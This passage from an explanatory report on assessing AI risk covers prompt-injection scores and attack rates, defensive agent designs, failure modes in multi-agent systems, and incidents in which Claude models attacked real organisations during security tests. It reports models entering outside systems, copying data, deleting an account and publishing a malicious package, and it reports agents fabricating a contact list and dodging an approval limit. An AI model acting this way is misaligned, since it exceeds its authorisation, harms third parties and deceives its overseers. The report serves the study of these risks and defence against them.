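| Scope | Changed | The damage reaches beyond the flawed component |
| Confidentiality | High | The attacker can read sensitive data |
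| Integrity | Low | The attacker can alter a little |
| Availability | None | The service keeps running |

The first four ratings describe how easy the flaw is to exploit, and the last three describe the technical damage. A fixed formula combines all eight into a score. If the only difference were that the victim had to click on something, the score would be 8.2.

The formula does not cover whether anyone is attempting the attack, what the data are worth or who would bear the loss. EchoLeak therefore scores 9.3 both for a florist whose mailbox contains delivery times and for a law firm whose mailbox contains merger plans. Organisations can add optional CVSS ratings for their own circumstances, but the published 9.3 does not include them. The score also stays the same after a repair. Positive Technologies still showed 9.3 in March 2026, ten months after Microsoft's fix removed nearly all the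 risk from this flaw.

A severity score therefore describes a failure mode. A company that copies it into a list of risks still has to add the likelihood of an attack, how much the company would lose, and an owner for the risk. Choosing an owner was awkward here because only Microsoft could repair Copilot, but its customers would have lost the data. Customers could still decide which mailboxes and files to connect to Copilot.

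### The repair test

The repair test is whether a weakness can be removed from the model or only contained by the design around it. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak in the product, but the repair did not give the underlying model a boundary between instructions and data, so another product built on the same model could fail in a similar way.

Many security specialists compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. On a badly written website, an attacker can type part of a command into an ordinary form, and the database will carry it out. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. This removes the cause, and SQL injection is now rare.

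David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because language models do not separate commands from data as databases do. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, or mark which text is data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection.

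The post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C doubts that they can fix this one. Risk owners should therefore expect a residual risk that no product will eliminate, and if they cannot tolerate it, a language model may be the wrong tool. Part of the worry comes from the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them, and better practices took a decade of breaches to spread.

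The argument about how models work is sound, but we cannot infer from it how often attacks succeed, because a model without a built-in boundary could still learn to respect one so consistently that attackers rarely get through. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but developers have since published much better results.

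### What developers measured in 2026

In OpenAI's own tests, 3.77% of indirect injection attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rate fell to 0.21% for its successor, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that searches for instructions they will wrongly follow.

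The security firm Gray Swan runs an outside benchmark built from attacks that people devised in public competitions. It estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. That chance fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, reports 1.0%, down from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5. The two companies' figures are only roughly comparable, because the sets of attacks and the active safeguards differed slightly.

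These are tests with known attacks, and a model may resist those but fail against new ones. The results also depend on which attacks are in the set. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark in July, according to The Decoder, and 4.8% in September, when Anthropic reported on a larger set of scenarios and attacks. Anthropic therefore also uses adaptive attackers, programs that keep refining their attacks. Its results for Claude Fable 5.1 varied widely:

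| Setting | Successful attempts, without injection safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
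| Browsing, attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

The 56.87% is partly a failure of the system around the model. Anthropic has a filter that looks for requests related to hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model. All the successful attacks were among these, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter, a safeguard against misuse for hacking, had therefore exposed users to the older model's greater weakness to prompt injection. The zero is not a clean measure of Fable 5.1 either, because the filter determined which requests it received.

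Later models continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the model doing about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers, but was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

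An assessor has to record the setting and the number of attempts when reporting a model's vulnerability to prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%.

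None of these percentages is the probability of a breach. Anthropic's adaptive attackers practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, and few real attackers have either advantage. But Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that obeys it. The furniture shop's estimate of 2% a year assumes 20 unrelated attempts at a fixed success rate. If one determined sender learned from each reply, the estimate would be too low.

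Training has made the limitation much smaller, but the model does not yet pass the repair test. An error rate of one in a thousand would be excellent if the errors were accidents, but here an attacker is searching for the inputs that cause them. Even with the safeguards on, the stronger attacker found an input that worked in 36 of 40 coding scenarios.

### Four design decisions

| Decision | What it changes | What it costs |
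|---|---|---|
| Train the model further | The limitation, which shrinks | Research and computing, which the model's developer has to pay for |
| Filter what the model reads | The likelihood of the failure mode | Extra processing, and some harmless text blocked |
| Remove or narrow a permission | The failure mode, if an essential part of it disappears; otherwise the severity | The tasks that needed the permission |
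| Separate planning from untrusted data | The failure mode, because planted text can no longer choose the agent's actions | Tasks in which the next step depends on what a document contains |

Further training is the only one of the four options that improves the model for every product built on it. The furniture shop cannot do this training, but it can choose a more resistant model and switch when a better one appears. OpenAI aims to strengthen resistance without making the model worse at legitimate tasks, so this option may have little downside for users.

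Filters are easy to add, but their protection is easy to overestimate. Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, cut the stronger attacker's successful attempts by more than three quarters but reduced the number of vulnerable scenarios only from 38 to 36. A filter like this stops most casual attempts but only delays a persistent attacker. David C is particularly wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Anthropic's strongest setting also checks the agent's outgoing actions, and this combination blocked all 1,100 attempts in the browsing test. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because those attacks did not adapt.

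Removing a permission works however easily the model can be manipulated. If the furniture shop's assistant could not look up orders, a planted instruction could not make it disclose them, but the assistant would also be of little use to customers who want to know where their sofa is. David C reports a less drastic rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The assistant could then look up only the orders of the customer whose email it was reading. Provided that the shop verified who had sent the email, a malicious customer could extract only what they were already entitled to see. The model would still be vulnerable to prompt injection, but the worst case would shrink from 20,000 customers to one. However, the assistant could no longer help a man who asks about a delivery his wife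 ordered.

The shop could also keep the permissions and have an employee approve every sensitive action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) accept in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that this works in theory, but warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Uber's operators showed the same weakness in Tempe. Approval is most useful when requests are rare.

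### Separating the plan from the documents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that an agent should be designed so that, once it has read untrusted text, the text cannot trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that come close to this, each of which restricts what the agent can do. The last column is an inference from how each design works.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | Usefulness lost |
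|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results | The agent cannot respond to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any documents | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email | The agent cannot change course |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong | Details that do not fit the restricted answer |
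| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads the documents and stores results that the first cannot see | Change the stored results | The planner cannot react to what the documents contain |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, which then processes the documents | Change the data that the program handles | Tasks that nobody can set out in advance |
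| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it | Influence the first step, but not the reply | The reply cannot take account of the user's exact words |

Suppose a user asks an agent with a calendar and a mailbox to send today's schedule to their boss. With the second pattern, the agent decides to read the calendar and then email the boss before it opens the calendar. An instruction planted in a calendar entry therefore cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says, so the boss may receive a false schedule.

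Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, the best-known system of the fifth kind, in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software, which does not follow instructions in the text it processes, then runs the program.

This separation protects the plan but not the data. If the plan includes sending an email, planted text could still supply a false address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value of where it came from and who may read it. Before the software uses a tool, it checks these records against rules the system's designers wrote, and allows or refuses the action.

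For example, a manager at the furniture shop asks an agent to send this week's delivery list to the haulier whose address is in Monday's email. The agent's program finds the email, has the second model extract the address, fetches the list and sends it. If somebody has planted a different address in the email, the software tracks that it came from outside the company, and a rule can forbid sending customers' details there. But the real haulier's address came from the same email, so the rule would also block the legitimate request unless the manager confirmed the address or the shop kept a list of approved hauliers. To get this security, the shop has to write good rules and accept some inconvenience.

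Researchers have compared CaMeL with undefended agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with instructions planted in some of the data. CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance", according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It also reports that CaMeL is much more secure than several simpler defences, including marking untrusted text and limiting the agent to the tools a task needs. A benchmark of set tasks probably understates the loss for open-ended work, such as "deal with whatever came in overnight", where nobody can write the plan before reading the messages.

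Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so they ask instead which narrower agents would still be useful. The falling attack rates of 2026 weaken the practical case for this caution when little is at stake, because a small remaining risk may then be acceptable. But lower attack rates are not a guarantee, and someone responsible for 20,000 customers' records may want one.

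Of the paper's ten applications, the customer-service chatbot is closest to the furniture shop's assistant. The paper matches it with two designs, the action selector and context minimisation. An action selector would choose among a few actions, such as sending a link to the returns policy, showing the customer's last order or calling a member of staff. It would also never invent a return period, because it would not write the answer itself, but the customer with the clearance sofa would have to wait for an employee.

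## Systems of several AI agents: failures that no single agent has

The furniture shop could have other agents check its assistant's work instead of limiting the assistant to a few fixed actions. It would then have a multi-agent system, in which two or more agents can affect what the others do or know. Extra agents may catch mistakes, but interactions between agents can also go wrong in ways that testing each agent alone may not reveal.

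The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two reports on systems of several AI agents with support from the Australian government. The first, from July 2025, covers systems that one organisation controls. The second, from August 2026, also covers agents that belong to different organisations and discusses who can prevent or limit each failure.

### Six failure modes, without severity

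*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a failure mode ("What could happen?") from a risk, which also includes the probability of the failure and the severity of its consequences. The paper describes six failure modes and illustrates each with an invented case.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
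| Cascading reliability failures | Agents accept another agent's error and build on it | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents order materials and lorries to match |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents misread, lose or leave out information | One agent calls a fragile electricity substation "stable", and another tells the public that power is back to normal |
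| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and reinforce one another's errors | A panel of planning agents falls in with the first proposal |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent wrongly assumes what others know or will do | One agent orders extra stock while another raises the price and kills demand |
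| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents meet their own targets at the organisation's expense | A stock agent splits its orders into $9,999 purchases to avoid a $10,000 approval limit |

Reid and colleagues explain how to estimate the likelihood of these failures but leave their severity to the organisation that deploys the agents, because it depends on the deployment, the use and how much risk the organisation is willing to take. They suggest asking how widely the harm could spread, how fast, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it could set off other failures.

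This division of work is sensible, but likelihood also depends on the deployment. Reid and colleagues recommend simulating the whole system before release, but warn that a simulation may leave out whatever causes failures in practice. They suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. For instance, if agents failed in 2% of simulated runs, a factor of three would give an estimate of 6%. The method doesn't include recommended values for the factor, so the organisation has to judge the likelihood partly for itself.

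### From risk factor to consequence

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal model in which risk factors produce a failure mode through some mechanism, and the failure mode has consequences. A risk factor is a condition of the deployment that makes a failure more likely, but an organisation may have several and still run its agents successfully. Prevention controls act before the failure, and recovery controls detect it and limit the damage. Assurance activities check that the controls work, and foundational controls, such as logs and agent identities, supply what the other controls need.

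In one of the paper's examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent. The recovery and assurance entries in the table below are additions to the example.

| Step | In the travel example |
|---|---|
| Risk factor | The agents pass requests to each other in free text |
| Failure mode | The request omits the departure airport and cabin class, and the booking agent fills them in as if the traveller were an executive at head office |
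| Consequence | The company pays for a business-class ticket from the wrong airport |
| Prevention control | A form with fixed fields; when one is empty, the booking agent has to ask |
| Recovery control | A period in which the company can cancel the booking |
| Assurance activity | Testers submit incomplete requests and check that the agent asks |

This model classifies four of the six failure modes from 2025 differently. Monoculture, conformity bias and mixed motives are now risk factors, and poor theory of mind is a mechanism behind communication failures. Monoculture and conformity bias can produce the failure mode of false consensus, in which agents agree on a wrong conclusion. The new classification is better because an AI model's tendency to agree with others is a property of that AI model, and it does no damage when agents never see one another's answers.

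Risk factors include more than limitations. Conformity bias is a limitation of the model, but the use of free-text messages is a design choice, and agents acting faster than people can review their actions is a problem of staffing and speed. An assessor who wants to know what to repair has to sort the risk factors by kind.

### The single-component test

In the single-component test, assessors run each part alone to see whether the failure appears. If it does not, replacing or retraining one part may not remove the failure.

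Suppose that three agents at the furniture shop decide whether each return request meets the shop's policy, and the shop follows the majority. Each agent gives the wrong yes-or-no answer 5% of the time, which is 400 mistakes in 8,000 requests. (The figures are invented.)

The majority is wrong only when at least two agents err on the same request. If the agents' errors are independent, the probability that exactly two err is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and the probability that all three err is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The total is 0.725%, so the vote produces 58 wrong decisions in 8,000. If the errors are identical, all three agents fail on the same 400 requests, and the vote corrects none of them.

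| Arrangement | Wrong decisions in 8,000 | Error rate | Requests on which the agents disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 400 | 5% | – |
| Three agents, independent errors | 58 | 0.7% | 1,140 |
| Three agents, independent on half the requests and identical on the rest | 229 | 2.9% | 570 |
| Three agents, identical errors | 400 | 5% | 0 |

Testing each agent alone would not show which row describes the system, because each agent scores 95% in every row. The shop could not rely on disagreement between agents as a warning either. If their errors are independent, staff could review the 1,140 requests on which the agents disagree, but if their errors are identical, the agents all agree whenever they are wrong.

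Correlated errors are easy to look for, even before the agents are connected. A tester can give every agent the same questions and compare which questions each one gets wrong, not just how many. In 2025, Reid and colleagues proposed this for the fraud-detection example, with a test set that includes kinds of fraud that are new to the agents.

Real models fall between the extremes. A study by Kim and colleagues, cited in a 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some matches would occur by chance. If every question had three equally tempting wrong answers, for example, two wrong models would match 33% of the time by chance. Even so, buying models from three companies would probably not give the shop three independent votes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026)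 proposes making agent systems reliable through redundancy and consensus, and how much that helps depends on how independent the errors are.

In a chain of agents, unlike in a vote, any one error can spoil the result. Suppose one agent finds the return policy, a second works out the deadline and a third writes the decision. Each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, and none corrects an earlier mistake. All three are right in 0.95³ of cases, or 85.7%, which leaves 1,141 wrong decisions in 8,000. With the same individual error rate, the shop can therefore get 58 wrong decisions from a vote or 1,141 from a chain.

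Testing one agent may reveal the error that starts a cascade, but a tester has to feed the other agents a wrong input to find out whether they will pass it on. Reid and colleagues report that in Barrak's study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The critic was there to catch mistakes, so adding a checking agent is a weak safeguard on its own.

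Some failures appear only when agents can see one another's answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised one another's estimates and a correct minority view disappeared. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other answers in the first round and varying the order in which agents contribute. This makes the agents less likely to copy one another, but it does not prevent errors that come from sharing the same underlying model.

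Reid and colleagues also describe a real case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. After that, every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

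Testing o3 alone could have revealed its tendency to make things up, but not the four-day search, which also required a shared file system and agents that trusted its contents. Using models from different companies did not prevent the failure. A record of who had created each file, and on what evidence, might have exposed the empty file sooner. The harm was slight, because the agents only wasted time.

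### Evidence from recorded runs

The best-known evidence on how often such failures occur is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues. They collected 200 traces, complete records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven open-source systems. Six expert annotators read the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and developed categories from what they saw instead of using a fixed list. A run counted as a failure if the system did not complete its task.

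To check the categories, three annotators independently labelled the same 15 traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, which is high on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce, although 15 traces is a small sample. Cemri and colleagues then used a language model to label a larger collection, which now has more than 1,600 traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model's labels matched the experts' labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

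The result was 14 failure modes in three categories:

- System design issues, such as an agent that ignores its role or repeats finished steps.
- Misalignment between agents, such as one that withholds information or fails to ask for clarification. About one failure in three was of this kind.
- Poor verification, such as ending a task without checking the result.

Some of these failures do not require several agents. An agent that repeats finished steps might do so alone, and under the single-component test, that failure would belong to the agent. But *Ask Your Advisor* points out that several of the failures between agents can occur only when agents communicate. A system whose agents never exchange messages will therefore score better on those measures, even if it completes fewer tasks.

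Cemri and colleagues also tried some repairs. In ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, clearer role descriptions raised the success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. The rate rose to 40.6% with a new structure, in which work ended only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the points raised in review had been addressed. The model stayed the same, so these gains came from the system around it. Neither repair was close to sufficient, since most of the tasks still failed.

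They concluded that better models would not fix every failure in their list either, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 2025 failure rates are out of date, but the categories remain useful. When *Ask Your Advisor* applied them in October 2026 to agents that could consult a stronger model, verification failures were still common on a software repair benchmark. Consultation also created a new problem, because agents often ignored advice they had not chosen to seek.

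Labelling failures is harder than one would expect from the kappa of 0.88. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had "grounded" their exchanges, which roughly means giving each other complete and confirmed information, with a kappa of only 0.398. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models disagreed about the cause of a failure even when they were given the same output and the same correct answer. It also found that 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the system produced a plausible but unusable answer and no error message. A company that counts only crashes would therefore miss most of its failures.

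A small sample can reveal the main kinds of failure but miss some rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific labels. A random sample of 50 runs included all the broad and narrower categories, but only 81% of the specific labels. Finding 99% of the labels took 2,000 runs. The rarest included sycophancy (agreeing too readily) and poor sharing of information. A company that tests a few dozen runs can't assume that the failures it missed are harmless, because rare failures can still be severe.

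### How Microsoft built its list

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose members attack the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a list of 27 failure modes in AI agents. Bryan, Severi and colleagues say in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* that the list came from a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In the standard form of this method, engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. They usually also rate how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect each failure is, to decide what to fix first.

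The team started with agents' abilities, such as remembering, acting on their surroundings and working with other agents, and looked for failures in each. It tested existing systems, reviewed their code and studied designs still in development. According to Microsoft, it also interviewed outside developers, and experts from across the company vetted the list. For each failure mode, Bryan and colleagues describe the possible effects, where it is likely to occur and a sample scenario. They do not score the failure modes because the effects depend on the system.

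Bryan and colleagues separate security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. They also separate "novel" failures, which occur only in agents, from "existing" ones, which occur in other AI systems too but matter more in agents. These divisions help a company assign the work to the right specialists. But like the MIT AI Risk Repository, their list of failures mixes limitations (hallucination), faults in the system (incorrect permissions) and harms (an organisation's loss of knowledge). They also include knowledge loss in their separate list of effects.

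Microsoft's June 2026 revision, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, added seven failure modes after a year of attacks on deployed agents. The attacks confirmed some of the original predictions, disproved others and revealed unexpected failures. They also showed that attackers could often get around human approval.

Two of the additions explain why Microsoft now calls for testing whole systems. In "session context contamination", information from early in a long task distorts later decisions, although no single step looks wrong. In "inter-agent trust escalation", one agent claims permissions it does not have, and the agent in charge accepts the claim without checking it. Testing the model with separate questions would miss both failures, so a tester has to follow a complete task and, for the second failure, include both agents.

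### Starting from parts or from losses

Khlaaf objects to using FMEA for AI because engineers developed it for random hardware faults, such as a valve wearing out, where they can estimate how often the fault occurs and trace its effects. Software does not wear out, and a system can cause harm through the interaction of parts that all work as specified, as largely happened with Uber's test car in Tempe.

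A careful analyst could go wrong in assessing the furniture shop's vote. For each of the three agents, the analyst would write that it may give a wrong answer, and that the effect is small because the other two will outvote it. Each entry is reasonable by itself, but none covers the possibility that all three agents fail at once.

Microsoft's work suggests that an analyst can answer this objection by treating the connections between parts as things that can fail. Bryan and colleagues did this when they included failures in the flow of communication between agents. They also tested real systems instead of relying on a table of parts, and said that their list was not exhaustive. In 2026, Microsoft advised developers to ask, for each failure mode, whether it could occur in their system, under what conditions, and what would detect or prevent it. Used this way, FMEA is a practical way to start,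 particularly for a team that has never asked how its agents might fail.

The reply is only partly convincing. Some of the seven additions reflect new technology, such as agents that operate a computer through its screen, and no method could have covered them fully in advance. But session context contamination arises from a series of steps that are each acceptable on their own, the kind of failure that FMEA would miss if Khlaaf's objection is right. Microsoft found it by attacking complete systems.

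System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts by naming the losses to prevent. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Next, the analyst asks whether each control action could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong for the circumstances, badly timed, or too long or short. Finally, the analyst works out what could lead to each unsafe case, including when nothing is broken.

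| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A part that can fail | A loss to prevent |
| Question about the returns vote | What happens if the first agent is wrong? | How could the vote refuse a valid return? |
| Likely answer | The other two outvote it | All three read the same outdated policy, and nobody is told because they agree |
| Main weakness | Easily misses shared causes and harmful interactions | Needs an accurate diagram of who controls what, and gives no likelihoods |

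STPA suits multi-agent systems better than FMEA because it looks for unsafe interactions from the start. It also takes more work, and its diagram may soon be wrong if agents can create other agents or choose whom to contact. A company could reasonably use FMEA for individual agents and their tools, and STPA for decisions that could cause serious harm. Neither method produces a complete risk assessment, because STPA does not estimate how likely a loss is and FMEA ratings are only as reliable as the evidence behind them.

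### Who can act when agents belong to different organisations

An accurate diagram is hardest to draw when the agents have different owners. Reid and colleagues (2026) sort systems into three tiers according to the least governance shared by any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Common governance | Who can act | At the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | Three of the shop's agents vote on returns |
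| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | Each organisation for its own agents; the platform or the parties to the agreement for what passes between them | The shop's buying agent deals with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace |
| Open | No common authority | Each organisation for its own agents; volunteers who adopt shared standards; for some failures, nobody yet | An unknown customer's agent asks for a refund |

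In one federated example, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer servers. During several days of negotiation, someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the seller's agent belonged to the same company, a manager could cancel the deal, but here the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

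Under the owner test, responsibility here is split between the buyer and the marketplace. The buyer must make its agent check the limit again before committing, and can accept the remaining risk of a bad purchase. But only the marketplace can introduce a cooling-off period for every deal. A company joining such a marketplace should find out which safeguards the operator provides before accepting the risk.

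Testing and investigation also become harder. No participant can test the complete system, because each sees only its own agents. After a failure, each has only its own logs, and investigators may not be able to combine them into one account. Reid and colleagues propose shared test environments and signed records, which the participants would have to agree on before a failure.

A system can change tier even if its owner changes nothing. The shop may have designed its returns service for people, but a customer can send an AI agent to make the claim. The service is then part of a system that includes an agent the shop has never tested. The shop could ask customers to declare their agents but could not make them do so.

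In the open tier, organisations cannot count on knowing whose agent they are dealing with. Technical standards for agent identities exist, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted body that issues them, and think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to do so. Until such a body exists, the furniture shop can own the risk of paying false refund claims, because it can limit what its agents may approve or send every claim to an employee. But it has no authority over other shops or over whoever might issue the identities, so it cannot own the risk that one person's many agents will pose as independent customers across thousands of shops.

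## AI agents that entered real systems during tests: one event, three descriptions

An AI agent can harm an organisation that never agreed to deal with it. During four security tests for Anthropic in 2026, the company's Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026.

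### The four incidents

Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find hidden information. The security firm Irregular built all four tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Anthropic runs such tests before releasing a model and switches off the usual safeguards against hacking to see what the model can do without them.

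| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times in all to abandon the task, and entered a third party's machine | One outside party, and a person whose details it read |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company and its users; the model copied user data and deleted an account |
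| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public repository | 15 outside systems that ran the package, including one whose owner's database the model then entered |
| Unreleased research model | Looked for other targets after its own had shut down, broke into a company's systems, then recognised the company as real and stopped | One company |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the company found all but the first of these incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. It stopped its security tests on 23 July and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed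 anything.

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January but was not discovered until August, in a set of records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

### Three ways to write it down

The Mythos 5 incident could go into an assessment in any of these forms:

| Written as | The sentence | What it suggests changing |
|---|---|---|
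| Propensity | During a long task, the model tends to explain away evidence that its surroundings are real, and to carry on when it may be harming someone. | Training |
| Failure mode | When a test environment that should be sealed has internet access, the model reaches real systems and nothing stops it. | Test infrastructure |
| Risk | Organisations that know nothing of the test may lose data or control of their systems. | Who may run such tests, on what conditions, and whom they must tell |

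In the July review, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a rough estimate of the likelihood and a poor forecast, because four of the six runs hit the same company and the search had missed the January run. But a developer that repeats its tests thousands of times can expect some very unlikely events.

The organisations exposed to the risk had not accepted it. When a bank's head of lending accepts a loss, the bank loses its own money, but the security vendor whose database Mythos 5 entered did not know about the test. Under the owner test, the risk belonged to Anthropic and Irregular, because they could have paid for better isolation or decided not to run the exercise.

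### Why propensity is a separate category

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its later experiments suggest that the models were biased in how they read the evidence and reckless in pursuing the task. Both would be propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way, as distinct from what a model is able to do.

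Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the history, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the systems as real for only 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

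This looks like more than a limitation, though one could call it that because the model is unreliable at weighing evidence over a long task. In another experiment, Anthropic returned to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that its surroundings were real. In 88% of the replays, up from about 11%, the model then wrote that its target might be real, but it went ahead in about 45% of them with or without the added evidence. Better recognition alone would not have stopped it. Publication by the original route fell to zero only when Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet.

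A propensity is a tendency of the model with no single trigger or effect, so it also differs from a failure mode. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour elsewhere, such as when Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation. One propensity can contribute to many failure modes, or to none if the system never gives the model an opportunity to act on it.

A propensity like this is also harder to measure than a typical limitation. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its turn, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. This makes the fixed-model test awkward to apply, because the rate more than halves while the model stays the same. An assessor has to record a propensity as a rate under stated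 conditions, preferably several.

The four incidents do not share one propensity. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the target 69% of the time without extra evidence that the company was real and 67% of the time with it. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 failed to check whether it had permission, so training it to recognise real systems would have addressed the wrong fault.

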